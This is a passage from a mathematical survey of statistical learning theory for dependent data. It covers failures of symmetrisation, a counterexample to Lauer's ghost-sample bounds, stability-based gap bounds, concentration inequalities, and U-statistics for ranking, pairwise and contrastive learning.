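where σ_1, …, σ_n are independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2, and the maximum again runs over the class. It measures how well the losses of some model can match pure noise. For zero-one losses and a class of VC dimension d, it is of order √(d/n) on every sample of n points, so it stays small even if the examples are strongly dependent. What dependence breaks is the link between this number and E[G].

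*Rank-Independent Spectral Hypergraph Sparsification via Global-Dictionary Chaining* (2026) writes out the standard proof for independent examples. It compares the real sample with a ghost sample Z_1′, …, Z_n′. Since the ghost sample's average loss has expected value R(h), Jensen's inequality gives

E[G] ≤ E[max (1/n) Σ (ℓ(h, Z_i′) − ℓ(h, Z_i))].

The next step multiplies each difference by its own random sign, which swaps Z_i and Z_i′ at a random set of positions. If the n pairs are independent, the swaps leave the joint distribution of the differences unchanged. Splitting the sum into its real and ghost halves then bounds E[G] by twice the Rademacher complexity. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025), a computer-checked version of this theory, states the swapping step for a product measure on pairs, so it also assumes that the pairs are independent.

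The classical bound can fail badly when the data are dependent. Suppose the two-state machine switches so rarely that all n states almost always agree. The class contains two models, one that always predicts A and one that always predicts B. Both have risk 1/2, but on nearly every sample one of them has empirical risk 0, so E[G] is close to 1/2. The Rademacher complexity is only about 0.4/√n, because on a sample of identical states the losses of one model are all 0 and those of the other are all 1. If the classical bound held, E[G] would be below 0.008 for n = 10,000. Stationarity and ergodicity are therefore not enough for a bound of the classical form, since the machine has both.

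*Rademacher Complexity of Stationary Sequences* (2011) uses a tangent sequence because an independent copy of a time series does not supply the necessary symmetry. The tangent sequence replaces each Z_i with a fresh draw from its conditional distribution given the actual past Z_1, …, Z_{i−1}. Given that past, the original and its replacement are exchangeable. However, the expected loss on the replacement is the next-step risk at that moment. In the slow machine, the model that has been right so far also has a next-step risk close to 0, so a comparison with the tangent sequence shows no gap. The paper concludes that bounds of the classical form remain valid for stationary time series, but the slow machine is a counterexample for the stationary risk.

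A sound way to symmetrise dependent data is to keep the signs dependent, as Dagan and colleagues do in their uniform convergence theorem. Under their condition α_log < 1/2, every weighted sum of these signs has tails no heavier than those of a normal variable, up to a factor that depends on α_log. Talagrand's majorising measure theorem then bounds the expected maximum over a class by a constant times the expected maximum for independent normal variables, which gives their bound in terms of Gaussian complexity. Bounding the fluctuations of G around E[G] requires only Dobrushin's condition, α < 1, so their theorem needs the stronger assumption only to bound E[G].

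Other papers restore the symmetry by using more of the process's structure. *Rademacher complexity for Markov chains* (2018) gives one random sign to each stretch between successive returns to a reference set, because these stretches are independent even though the examples are not. *Rademacher learning rates for iterated random functions* (2025) proves uniform convergence for Markov chains whose update rule brings any two starting points closer together, without requiring the chain to be irreducible or aperiodic. The doubling map run backwards is one such chain.

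According to *Generalization for slowly mixing processes*, many of these transfers from independent data multiply the required number of observations by the mixing time. The paper proposes an alternative that avoids this factor and is uniform over very large classes of losses.

### Lauer's independent ghost sample

An ordinary ghost sample can fail because it inherits the dependence in the data. In *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, Lauer (2023) instead draws each Z_i′ from the distribution of Z_i alone, independently of the real sample and the other ghost examples. He concludes that the standard bounds hold for dependent data in their classical form, with no mixing coefficient and no reduction in sample size.

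The risk in these theorems is

(1/n) Σ E[ℓ(h, Z_i)],

the average, over the positions in the sample, of the expected loss at that position. For a stationary process this is the stationary risk. Lauer distinguishes it from the average next-step risk along the observed trajectory, and considers it the right choice when an engineer fits a model to a dynamical system offline and the system may be reset before the model is used. For a process that drifts, it describes the distributions that produced the training data, not the future.

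The first step of the proof is correct. For losses between 0 and 1 and nε² ≥ 2, it states that

P(G ≥ ε) ≤ 2 P(G′ ≥ ε/2),

where G′ is the largest difference between a model's average loss on the ghost sample and its average loss on the real one. The proof fixes the real sample and the model with the largest gap, and then applies Chebyshev's inequality to the ghost sample. It needs the ghost examples to be independent, but not the real ones.

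The conclusion nevertheless fails when all examples are copies. If a model's n losses all copy one fair coin toss, the gap is 1/2 in half of all samples. For a class that contains only this model, the theorem puts the gap below

2√(2 ln(2/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.054.

The error is in the step that introduces random signs. Each difference between a ghost loss and a real loss is symmetric, so multiplying it alone by a random sign does not change its distribution. Lauer infers that multiplying all n differences by independent signs does not change the distribution of their sum. This requires the differences to be jointly symmetric, and with the copies they are not. If the repeated loss is 0, every difference is 0 or +1, and their average is close to 1/2. After multiplication by independent signs, the average has a standard deviation of about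 0.007.

Lauer's Rademacher bounds also rely on a version of McDiarmid's inequality for arbitrary dependent sequences. The copies are a counterexample to this inequality too, because their mean is always 1/2 away from its expectation. The proof bounds each martingale difference by the lowest and highest values that the function's conditional expectation can take as example i varies. These bounds must be known before example i is revealed. But for the mean of the copies, the lower bound at the first step is (n − 1)Z_1/n, which depends on Z_1 because the later examples keep its value while the first example varies.

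### A guarantee for all Lipschitz losses

For one very large class, the Devroye inequality controls the expected gap as well as its fluctuations. The setting is the map with an indifferent fixed point, for α below 4 − √15. The empirical measure puts weight 1/n on each observed point, and the invariant measure μ is the stationary distribution. The Kantorovich distance κ between the two is the largest difference between the averages that they give to any 1-Lipschitz function. Chazottes and colleagues prove that there are constants c and D such that, for every t > 0 and every n,

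P(κ > t + c/n^(1/4)) ≤ D/(nt²).

To read this as a learning guarantee, treat the loss of each model as a function of the observed point. If that function changes by at most L per unit of distance, the gap of the model is at most Lκ in absolute value. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such model therefore has a gap of at most

L (c/n^(1/4) + √(D/(nδ))),

whichever way the learner chose it. For example, a learner might summarise the stationary distribution by a few representative points, with the distance to the nearest representative as the loss. This loss is 1-Lipschitz for any number of representatives in any positions. The guarantee even covers the learner who declares every observation a representative and so reaches an empirical risk of zero.

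The second term comes from the Devroye inequality, because moving one observation by a distance r changes κ by at most r/n. Chazottes and colleagues take the first term from their earlier work on the inequality's consequences, but a short calculation shows where the rate comes from. On an interval, κ is the area between two curves: the fraction of observations up to s, and the stationary probability of lying below s. The fraction jumps when an observation crosses s, so it is not a Lipschitz function of the observations. Replace the jump by a ramp of width ε, which changes the area by at most ε in total. Each smoothed fraction is now an average of a function with slope 1/ε, and by the Devroye inequality its standard deviation is at most √D/(ε√n). Adding up over an interval of length 1 + ε gives

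E[κ] ≤ ε + (1 + ε)√D/(ε√n).

The choice ε = (D/n)^(1/4) makes the right side 2(D/n)^(1/4) + √(D/n), which has the rate in the theorem.

The same calculation applies to the doubling map, where D = 1/4. For a million observations, it bounds the expected distance by 0.045, about twenty times the fluctuation term of 0.0022 at δ = 0.05. Much of that bound is an artefact of the ramp. The expected distance is of order 1/√n, because the correlations of the unsmoothed jump functions also decay exponentially for this map.

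In d ≥ 3 dimensions, the expected Kantorovich distance falls only as n^(−1/d), even for independent points, because the class of all Lipschitz functions becomes too rich. High-dimensional data therefore require a smaller class. The guarantee also excludes the zero-one loss, which is not Lipschitz.

Another theorem of Chazottes and colleagues partly fills this second gap. It bounds the integral of the absolute difference between the true density and a kernel density estimate, which blurs each observed point over a small width a_n. If one computes the empirical risk from the blurred points, this integral limits the difference between true and empirical risk for every loss between 0 and 1, including the zero-one loss. But the bound falls slowly, roughly as n^(−0.155) for α = 0.1 and the best width, so halving it takes almost 90 times as many observations.

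### The gap of the trained model

The stability route avoids the class altogether. Write A(S) for the model that the algorithm returns on the sample S, and let

g(S) = R(A(S)) − R_n(A(S)).

Suppose that the algorithm is γ-stable. Changing one training example then moves the risk by at most γ. In the empirical risk, the n − 1 losses on the unchanged examples move by at most γ each, and the loss on the changed example moves by at most 1, which together contribute at most γ + 1/n. Each sensitivity constant of g is therefore at most 2γ + 1/n, and approximate tensorisation gives

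Var(g) ≤ C(1 + 2γn)²/(4n).

By Chebyshev's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

g ≤ E[g] + (1 + 2γn)√(C/(4nδ)).

If γ is of order 1/n, the last term has the same order as the corresponding term for the largest gap over a class, but if γ is of order 1/√n, the last term does not shrink as n grows.

For independent data, E[g] is at most γ in absolute value. The classical proof swaps a training example for a fresh one and compares two models whose training sets differ only in that example. When the data are dependent, the swap itself can change expected values.

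A simple learner shows the effect exactly. Code state A of the two-state machine as 1 and state B as 0, and let the learner forecast every future state by the mean Ȳ of the observed states, with squared error as the loss. Changing one state moves Ȳ by at most 1/n and the loss by at most 2/n, so γ = 2/n. The stationary risk of the forecast is 1/4 + (Ȳ − 1/2)², and its empirical risk is 1/4 − (Ȳ − 1/2)². The gap is the difference,

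g = 2(Ȳ − 1/2)²,

and its expected value is twice the variance of Ȳ, or 1 divided by twice the effective sample size. For independent states this is 0.5/n, within the limit of 2/n. For the two-state machine it is about 9.5/n, almost five times the limit. If all states are copies, the gap is 1/2 in every sample, although γ is still 2/n.

The remedy is to leave a gap between the training points and the test point. Suppose the learner trains on the examples up to time t − b and we test the model on example t. Given the training data, the expected test loss differs from the model's stationary risk by at most the mixing coefficient φ(b). In the two-state machine, a gap of 44 steps brings this coefficient below 0.005. *Three rates of convergence or separation via U-statistics in a dependent framework* (2021) uses such a gap for a learner that updates its model as data arrive. At each time t, the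 analysis tests the model from b_n steps earlier, and the remaining error is small because the chain converges rapidly to its stationary distribution from any starting point. For the training error itself, the gap has to be inside the sample, which is why Mohri and Rostamizadeh delete the points around the exchanged example.

Separation discards the information that the latest observations carry about the next one. Losing it doesn't matter for the stationary risk, but a forecaster may want it. *Conditional Risk Minimization* (Zimin and Lampert, 2015) therefore estimates the next-step risk directly, using methods from non-parametric time-series prediction, and proves that the estimator converges to this risk uniformly over the class.

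### How much Chebyshev's inequality loses

Both routes use Chebyshev's inequality, which gives weak guarantees at high confidence. For independent examples, McDiarmid's inequality replaces the Chebyshev term √(1/(4nδ)) with √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). At δ = 0.01, the two terms are 5/√n and 1.52/√n, so Chebyshev's inequality requires about 11 times as many examples for the same margin. At δ = 10⁻⁶, they are 500/√n and 2.63/√n, and it requires about 36,000 times as many.

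With dependent data, however, the weak bound can be tight. Suppose we toss a fair coin ten times. For each of the 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 non-empty sets of tosses, let the parity be 1 if the number of heads in the set is odd and 0 otherwise. Any two sets differ in at least one toss, and reversing that toss changes one parity but not the other, so neither parity helps to predict the other. The 1,023 parities are therefore pairwise independent, and each equals 1 with probability 1/2.

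Let these parities be the losses of a fixed model on 1,023 examples. All correlations are zero, so the variance of the empirical risk is 1/(4 × 1,023) and the effective sample size is the full 1,023. If all ten tosses are zero, which happens with probability 1/1,024, every parity is zero, so the empirical risk is 0 while the risk is 1/2. In every other case exactly 512 parities are 1, and the empirical risk is 512/1,023, very close to the risk. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of an error of at least 1/2 by 1/1,023, which is almost exact. If the examples were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of about 10^(−222). An argument that uses only the variance of the empirical risk, or equivalently the effective sample size, therefore cannot improve much on Chebyshev's inequality.

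Approximate tensorisation contains more than one variance, because it holds for every function of the sample. (It fails for the parities, since the others determine each one.) One can apply it to exponentials of f as well as to f. Let v = Σ c_i², and take λ > 0. If redrawing example i lowers f, then exp(λf/2) falls by at most (λc_i/2) exp(λf/2). Counting only the redraws that lower f, as in Hirshberg's argument, gives

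E[exp(λf)] − (E[exp(λf/2)])² ≤ (Cvλ²/4) E[exp(λf)].

This bounds the exponential moment at λ by the square of the moment at λ/2, times 1/(1 − Cvλ²/4). Start at λ = 1/√(Cv) and repeat the step with λ/2, λ/4 and so on. The accumulated factors multiply to about 1.72, and Markov's inequality gives

P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t/√(C Σ c_i²)).

For the largest gap, the last term of the guarantee becomes √(C/n) ln(2/δ). The table compares the margins for independent examples, where C = 1. For dependent examples, the margins in the first two rows grow by a factor of √C, and McDiarmid's inequality no longer applies.

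| Bound on G − E[G] | δ = 0.01 | δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev's inequality | 5/√n | 500/√n |
| Approximate tensorisation applied to exponentials | 5.3/√n | 14.5/√n |
| McDiarmid's inequality | 1.52/√n | 2.63/√n |

For 100,000 steps of the two-state machine and δ = 0.001, the exponential argument reduces the margin from 0.67 to 0.32, using no information beyond C = 181.

The same trick does not work for the Devroye inequality, which bounds a variance by worst-case slopes. The steepest slope of exp(λf/2) depends on the largest value of f, which may be far above its typical values. The Devroye inequality alone does not imply an exponential bound, because the map with an indifferent fixed point satisfies it and yet has deviations whose probability falls only as a power of n.

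### Exponential bounds for stable algorithms

For independent examples there are exponential versions of the Efron–Stein inequality itself. Let V be the sum, over all i, of the expected squared decrease in f when example i alone is redrawn, given the current sample. The ordinary inequality says that Var(f) ≤ E[V]. An inequality that Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart published in 2003 says that, for every θ > 0 and 0 < λ < 1/θ,

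ln E[exp(λ(f − E[f]))] ≤ (λθ/(1 − λθ)) ln E[exp(λV/θ)].

If V never exceeds a number v, letting θ tend to zero gives P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(4v)). V can also be unbounded, as long as large values of V are rare.

Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári use this freedom to weaken the stability assumption. The γ-stability used above is a worst case over all samples and test points, which is too strong for many problems. In binary classification with the zero-one loss, no non-trivial algorithm satisfies it with γ < 1, because there is always a sample where one example changes a prediction. They replace it with L_q stability, measured by a coefficient β_q. This is the q-th root of the expected q-th power of the change in loss, on an independent test example, when the learner drops one training example. β_q depends on the distribution of the data, and rare large changes hardly affect it when q is small.

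Their main theorem concerns the leave-one-out estimate, which trains the model n times, omits a different example each time, and averages the losses on the omitted examples. For losses in [0, 1], with probability at least 1 − 2δ, it differs from the risk by at most

β_1(n) + 4√((nβ_2(n − 1)² + C_1) ln(2/δ)) + C_2 ln(2/δ),

where C_1 and C_2 depend on how fast the higher coefficients β_q grow with q. Confidence now enters through ln(2/δ) instead of 1/√δ. A version for unbounded losses covers ridge regression with unbounded responses, which is not uniformly stable at all.

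A guarantee based on the training error needs an additional condition. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári describe a classifier that returns the label of the nearest training example if that example lies within a distance that shrinks faster than 1/n, and otherwise answers 1. A fresh test point almost never lies that close to a training example, so dropping one example rarely changes the prediction and the rule is very stable. Yet it reproduces every training label, so its training error is zero whatever its risk. To exclude such rules, Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári also measure how much the loss on a training example changes when the learner drops that example. The leave-one-out estimate does not have this problem with independent data. In a time series, though, the examples just before and after the omitted one stay in the training set, so leaving out one point does not provide the separation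 that dependent data require.

For algorithms that do satisfy γ-stability, the dependence on γ has improved in several steps. McDiarmid's inequality, which Bousquet and Elisseeff applied to stable algorithms in 2002, gives a stability term of order γ√(n ln(1/δ)). Feldman and Vondrák showed in 2018 that for losses in [0, 1] the mean squared gap is of order γ² + 1/n. The variance bound from the sensitivity constants is of order nγ² + 1/n, so even for independent data it can be too large by a factor of n. Later work reduced the high-probability stability term to γ ln n ln(1/δ). Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, remove the factor ln n and prove that, with high probability, the gap is at most a constant times

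γ ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n).

They also show that no bound that depends only on γ, n and δ can have a better order in the worst case. When γ = 1/√n, the 2002 bound does not shrink as n grows, while the new one falls as 1/√n.

The proof splits the gap into two parts. The first is the sampling error of the average loss function, which averages the trained model's loss over all the samples the learner might have seen. The second is the difference between the actual loss function and this average. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen write the second part as a sum of dependent terms, but they build these terms from independent observations and use that independence to control the sum. The result needs some such condition, because the mean forecaster on copied states has a gap of 1/2, while the formula would give a gap of order 1/√n at fixed confidence.

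## U-statistics: averages over pairs that share examples

Losses that compare two examples also lead to sums of dependent terms. The training error averages such a loss over the pairs in the sample, and two pairs that share an example are dependent even when the examples are independent.

### Losses that compare examples

*Ranking and Empirical Minimization of U-statistics* (Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, 2008) studies ranking, where a learned rule decides which of two items is better, as when a search engine compares documents by relevance or a lender compares applicants by credit risk. The ranking risk is the probability that the rule puts two new, independent items in the wrong order. The natural estimate is the fraction of the n(n − 1)/2 training pairs that the rule misorders. If the labels are binary and the rule orders items by a score, minimising this risk is the same as maximising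 the AUC, the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one.

The goal of metric learning is to find a distance under which examples with the same label, such as two photographs of one face, are close together. In *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization*, Davy, Clémençon and Laclau (2026) write its loss as a penalty that grows as same-label pairs move apart and as different-label pairs move closer together. Contrastive learning compares larger groups, each with an anchor, a "positive" from the anchor's class and k "negatives" from other classes. The loss is low if the anchor's learned representation is more similar to the positive's than to the negatives'.

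The training error in all these problems is a U-statistic. For pairs, it is the average of a symmetric function q, called the kernel:

U = (2/(n(n − 1))) Σ q(Z_i, Z_j),

where the sum runs over all pairs i < j. Its expected value θ is the expected loss on two independent examples, which is the risk. Zhou, Lei and Kabán (2025), in *Randomized Pairwise Learning with Adaptive Sampling*, trace the difficulty of such problems to the fact that each example takes part in many pairs.

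### The variance of an average over pairs

Two numbers determine the variance of U when the examples are independent and identically distributed. One is the variance of the loss on a single pair, ζ2 = Var(q(Z, Z′)). For the other, fix one example and average the loss over its partner:

ζ1 = Var(E[q(Z, Z′) | Z]).

Suppose two pairs have exactly one example in common. Given that example, their losses are independent and have the same mean, so their covariance is ζ1. Each pair has 2(n − 2) such neighbours, because either of its members can combine with any of the n − 2 other examples. Pairs with no common example are independent. Adding up the covariances and dividing by the number of pairs gives

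Var(U) = 2[2(n − 2)ζ1 + ζ2] / (n(n − 1)).

For example, the kernel q(x, y) = (x − y)²/2 makes U the usual sample variance. On standard normal data, q is the square of a standard normal variable, so ζ2 = 2. With x fixed, the average of q over y is (x² + 1)/2, so ζ1 = 1/2. The formula gives Var(U) = 2/(n − 1), which is 0.02 for n = 101. If the 5,050 pairs in a sample of this size were independent, the variance would be 2/5,050, about 50 times smaller. U has the same variance as an average over 100 independent pairs, which is twice as many as the 50 disjoint pairs the sample can provide.

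### Hoeffding's decomposition and degenerate kernels

For an average over pairs, Hoeffding's decomposition has only terms for single examples, h, and interactions between two examples, g. Let

h(z) = E[q(z, Z′)] − θ

g(z, z′) = q(z, z′) − θ − h(z) − h(z′).

Substituting these into U gives

U = θ + (2/n) Σ h(Z_i) + (2/(n(n − 1))) Σ g(Z_i, Z_j).

The interaction g has mean zero when either of its arguments is fixed and the other is random, so all the terms are uncorrelated. For instance, when Z_1 and Z_2 are fixed, g(Z_1, Z_3) averages to zero over Z_3, and so does its product with g(Z_1, Z_2). Each interaction therefore has variance ζ2 − 2ζ1, the linear part of U has variance 4ζ1/n, and the interaction part has variance 2(ζ2 − 2ζ1)/(n(n − 1)). Adding the variances of the two parts gives the formula above again. Since the variance of g cannot be negative, ζ1 is at most ζ2/2, and Var(U) is at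 most 2ζ2/n. The average over all pairs in a sample therefore never has a larger variance than an average over n/2 independent pairs.

In the normal example, h(x) = (x² − 1)/2 and g(x, y) = −xy. The Efron–Stein bound counts the interaction part twice, so it is

2/n + 4/(n(n − 1)) = 2(n + 1)/(n(n − 1)).

This exceeds the true variance by a factor of (n + 1)/n, or about 1% for n = 101.

A kernel is degenerate if ζ1 = 0, that is, if the average loss over all partners is the same for every example. One such kernel is q(x, y) = xy for data with mean zero. The linear part vanishes, so all the variance comes from interactions and the Efron–Stein bound is exactly twice the variance. The variance is 2ζ2/(n(n − 1)), the same as for an equal number of independent pairs, because the losses on pairs that share an example are uncorrelated. But these losses are still dependent, which affects the tails of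 U. For the kernel xy on standard normal data, nU converges in distribution to the square of a standard normal variable minus 1, so large positive deviations are much more likely than under a normal distribution.

### Learning bounds from disjoint pairs

Hoeffding bounded the tails of U by a device that needs no decomposition. Shuffle the examples and pair those in the first half with those in the second. The average loss over these ⌊n/2⌋ disjoint pairs is an average of independent terms, and the mean of this average over all n! shuffles is U. (Covering all pairs with as few such rounds as possible is a colouring problem.) By Jensen's inequality, the exponential moments of U are no larger than those of the average over one round. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality for independent terms therefore extends to

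P(|U − θ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2⌊n/2⌋t²).

For n = 1,000, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.061, compared with 0.043 for the mean of 1,000 independent losses.

The device also works for a class of rules, because the largest gap of an average is at most the average of the largest gaps. The expected largest gap over all pairs is therefore no larger than over ⌊n/2⌋ independent pairs, where classical symmetrisation applies. Let R be the expected Rademacher complexity of the class on those pairs. Clémençon and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the rule with the lowest empirical ranking risk exceeds the best risk in the class by at most

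4R + 4√(ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)).

For a class of VC dimension V, R is of order √(V/n). The Efron–Stein inequality also bounds the variance of the largest gap. Each example belongs to n − 1 pairs, so every sensitivity constant is at most 2/n and the variance is at most 1/n, compared with the bound of 1/(4n) for losses on single examples.

As Clémençon and colleagues point out, the argument from disjoint pairs gives the same guarantee to a learner who uses one round of disjoint pairs and ignores all the others. Any benefit from the other pairs must come from the smaller variance. Maurer proves an inequality whose leading term has the correct variance. For a kernel with values in [−1, 1] and δ ≤ 1/e, with probability at least 1 − δ,

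U − θ ≤ √(8ζ1 ln(1/δ)/n) + (4a + 8/3) ln(1/δ)/n,

where a measures the strength of the interactions and is at most 5.

The difference between the two variances grows with the number of examples in the kernel. A random forest, for example, is a U-statistic of order b because it averages the predictions of decision trees that each use a subsample of b examples. In *Order-Explicit Linearization of High-Dimensional U-Statistics*, Ritzwoller and Syrgkanis (2026) consider forests for which the variance in the leading term of Hoeffding's inequality is too large by a factor of order b. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − C/(nd) for a constant C, d bounded U-statistics of order b all lie within order (b/n) ln²(dn) of their linear parts. If each U-statistic is one model's empirical risk on pairs, comparing d models by these risks is therefore nearly the same as comparing them by ordinary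 averages.

### Fast rates for ranking

The smaller variance pays off when the learner has to tell a nearly optimal rule from an optimal one. Let Λ(r) be the excess ranking risk of a rule r over the best possible rule. Take as the kernel the difference between the losses of these two rules on a pair, and let h_r be its linear part. Clémençon and colleagues assume that there are constants c > 0 and 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 such that

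Var(h_r) ≤ c Λ(r)^α

for every rule r in the class. If the class has VC dimension V, then with probability at least 1 − δ the excess risk of the learned rule is at most twice that of the best rule in the class, plus a constant times

(V ln(n/δ)/n)^(1/(2−α)).

Up to logarithms, the rate is the usual 1/√n when α = 0, where the condition always holds, and 1/n when α = 1. The proof shows that the interaction part is of order V/n over the whole class at once, so the learner is in effect minimising an ordinary average.

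For binary labels, let η(x) be the probability that item x is positive. The condition holds with a given α if E[|η(x) − η(X′)|^(−α)] is bounded over all x, which is true for every α < 1 if η(X) has a bounded density. So the learner comes close to the rate 1/n even if positive and negative items are hard to tell apart. The corresponding argument for disjoint pairs would need η(x) and η(x′) to differ by at least a fixed amount for any two different items x and x′, which is possible only if η(X) has a discrete distribution.

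A small example shows why using all pairs helps. Let items be uniform on [0, 1] with η(x) = x, and suppose a rule orders them correctly except that it reverses the order within each of 100 blocks of length 0.01. Two items share a block with probability 0.01, and their values of η then differ by 0.0033 on average, so the excess risk is only 0.000033. The difference in loss on a single pair has a variance of about 0.0033, because a misordered pair counts fully however close the two items are. After averaging over partners, the gains and losses within a block nearly cancel, and the remaining variance, ζ1, is about 0.0000056. Reducing the standard deviation of the estimated excess risk to the size of the excess risk requires about 6 million examples with disjoint pairs, but only about 20,000 with all pairs.

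In noiseless regression, where an item determines its label, the condition always holds with α = 1. *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (Therezien, Clémençon and colleagues, 2026) obtains rates of order 1/n under mild conditions for a different task, predicting quantiles of the similarity score between two photographs from attributes such as age and hair colour. The purpose is to analyse the errors of face recognition systems.

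### Using only some of the pairs

A million examples form 500 billion pairs, too many to evaluate. An incomplete U-statistic averages the loss over only M of them. Suppose the analyst draws the M pairs at random with replacement. Given the data, the draws are independent and have mean U, so the variance of their average is

Var(U) + (ζ2 − Var(U))/M.

In the normal example with n = 101, averaging over a random 990 of the 5,050 pairs gives a variance of 0.022, compared with 0.020 for all the pairs. Drawing 45 examples and averaging over all 990 pairs among them takes the same amount of computation, but the variance is 2/44, or 0.045.

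Davy and colleagues show that this advantage of sampling pairs is general, and improve on equal probabilities by giving each pair its own. They include each pair independently and divide its loss by its probability, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The best probabilities are proportional to the root-mean-square loss expected from easily computed side information, such as the distance between low-dimensional projections of two images. With the same side information and the same expected number of pairs, no plan that samples examples independently has a smaller variance. The gain is largest when few pairs contribute much to the risk. In an artificial task where 0.9% of the pairs accounted for 93% of the total risk, this method reduced the variance by a factor of up to 121 compared with uniform sampling of pairs.

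They also prove that a number of pairs proportional to n is enough to preserve the 1/√n rate of learning. Fast rates need more pairs. In the example with 100 blocks and n = 20,000, sampling M pairs uniformly adds a variance of about 0.0033/M, so keeping this below the variance of U takes about 3 million of the 200 million pairs.

High-confidence guarantees require even more sampled groups. Maurer proves that sampling M groups of examples adds a term of order ln²(1/δ)/√M to his inequality. With his worst-case constants for pairs and δ = 0.05, this term falls below 2, the full range of the kernel, only when M exceeds about 300,000. When M = n², the term is of order 1/n, like the interaction term of the complete statistic. Sampling n² groups saves no computation for pairs, because there are fewer than n² of them, but it does for kernels of three or more examples.

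If the kernel is unbounded and has only a finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality is again the natural tool, but its bound depends poorly on δ. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *On Finite-sample Concentration of Median of Incomplete U-Statistics*, improve this dependence by drawing K batches of M pairs, averaging the kernel within each batch, and taking the median of the K averages. The median can be far off only if at least half of the averages are. The batches are dependent because they share examples, but they are independent given the data. The error is of order √(ln(1/δ)/n), whereas applying McDiarmid's inequality directly gives only n^(−1/4). With one choice of parameters, the method uses only about n/9 pairs in total, although the constants in the bound are then large.

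Training algorithms also sample pairs. Stochastic gradient descent updates the model after each sampled pair, often with a preference for pairs that have large gradients. Zhou and colleagues prove generalisation bounds that hold for any such preference, even one learned from the data. For smooth convex losses, n steps suffice for a gap of order

(KL + ln(1/δ))/√n,

up to logarithmic factors. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the sampled sequence of pairs and that of a uniformly random sequence. For independent draws, the divergences of the single steps add up. If each step contributes 0.01, then KL is 0.01n and the bound grows with n. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the sampling stays very close to uniform.

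### Contrastive learning from a fixed pool

Earlier theory of contrastive learning assumed that the learner sees independent groups of examples. In practice, it usually assembles groups from a fixed pool of N labelled examples, and each example appears in many of them. Nong and Ledent (2025), in *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning under Non-IID Settings*, prove bounds for this practice. They treat the risk of each class as a separate U-statistic and apply Hoeffding's device of disjoint groups to it. Each group uses two examples of its class and k from other classes, so a class with N_r examples yields

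min(⌊N_r/2⌋, ⌊(N − N_r)/k⌋)

disjoint groups. With 10,000 examples in 100 equal classes and k = 10, each class has more than 10^37 possible groups, but at most 50 disjoint ones. For balanced classes and small k, the resulting bound is of order √(R/N), where R is the number of classes. Training on a random sample of M groups adds a term of order 1/√M.

For unbalanced classes, this analysis requires an accurate estimate for every class, so N has to grow in proportion to 1/ρ_min, where ρ_min is the probability of the rarest class. In *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (Nong and Ledent, 2026), they remove this requirement. The error for class r is of order √(2/(Nρ_r)), but it enters the total risk with weight ρ_r. If the supply of negatives is not the bottleneck, the total error is therefore of order

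√(2/N) Σ √ρ_r ≤ √(2R/N).

The last step follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and holds for any class probabilities. When we account for the negatives, N must be of order max(R, k).

This is still too many examples when there are very many classes. A second estimator pools the classes by averaging over groups whose negatives may come from any class, and subtracts the contribution of collisions, in which a negative belongs to the anchor's class. The required number of examples is of order k/(1 − τ)², where τ is the probability of a collision. With 10,000 equally common classes and k = 100, τ is about 1%, so this expression is about 102, while max(R, k) is 10,000.

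### When the examples are dependent too

The examples can also be dependent, as in the two-state machine. Suppose the kernel is 1 if two states differ and 0 if they agree. Two independent draws from the stationary distribution differ with probability 1/2, so θ = 1/2. The kernel is degenerate because this probability is still 1/2 when one draw is fixed at either A or B.

Dependence makes U biased. Two states k steps apart differ with probability (1 − 0.9^k)/2, so nearby pairs agree more often than independent states would. Averaged over all pairs, the bias is about −9/n. For 100,000 steps that is −0.00009, which hardly matters for a bound of order 1/√n. But its size is about 13 times the standard deviation that U would have if the states were independent, so it matters for fast rates and degenerate kernels. Leaving out all pairs less than 44 steps apart reduces the bias to about −0.1/n.

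The decomposition still holds as an identity, but its terms are now correlated. When times i and j are far apart, the pair of states at i and j has no state in common with the pair at i + 1 and j + 1, but the interaction terms of the two pairs have a correlation of about 0.9², or 0.81. The variance of U would be about 0.5/n² for independent states. For the machine it is about 180/n², larger by a factor of 19² = 361, whereas the variance of a linear part would grow only by a factor of up to 19. So n steps of the machine give about as much information as n/19 independent examples, and their pairs about as much as the pairs of those n/19 examples.

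Approximate tensorisation captures this effect, because redrawing one state changes U by an amount proportional to the imbalance between A's and B's among the other states, which is usually small. With C = 181, the inequality bounds the variance by about 361/n² for long runs, which is twice the true value. The same factor of two appears for a degenerate kernel with independent examples.

Bounds from sensitivity constants don't capture this, because they allow for the worst imbalance, but they do cover whole classes of rules. If a pairwise loss between 0 and 1 depends on one state from each of two times, the sensitivity constants of the largest gap are at most 2/n, twice those for ordinary losses. Paulin's inequality then puts the largest gap over 100,000 steps within 0.066 of its expected value with 95% confidence. The expected value, which includes the bias from nearby pairs, needs a separate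 bound.

### U-statistics of Markov chains

Duchemin, De Castro and Lacour prove an exponential bound for degenerate kernels in *Concentration inequality for U-statistics of order two for uniformly ergodic Markov chains* (2020). The kernel must be bounded, and the chain must satisfy two conditions:

- There are a number of steps m, a constant δ > 0 and a distribution μ such that, from every state, the chain is in any set A after m steps with probability at least δμ(A). This is uniform ergodicity.
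- There are a constant K and a distribution ν such that, from every state, the chain moves into any set A in one step with probability at most Kν(A).

If the kernel is at most B in absolute value, then for every u ≥ 1, with probability at least 1 − βe^(−u) ln n,

U − θ ≤ κB ln n [u/n + (u/n)²],

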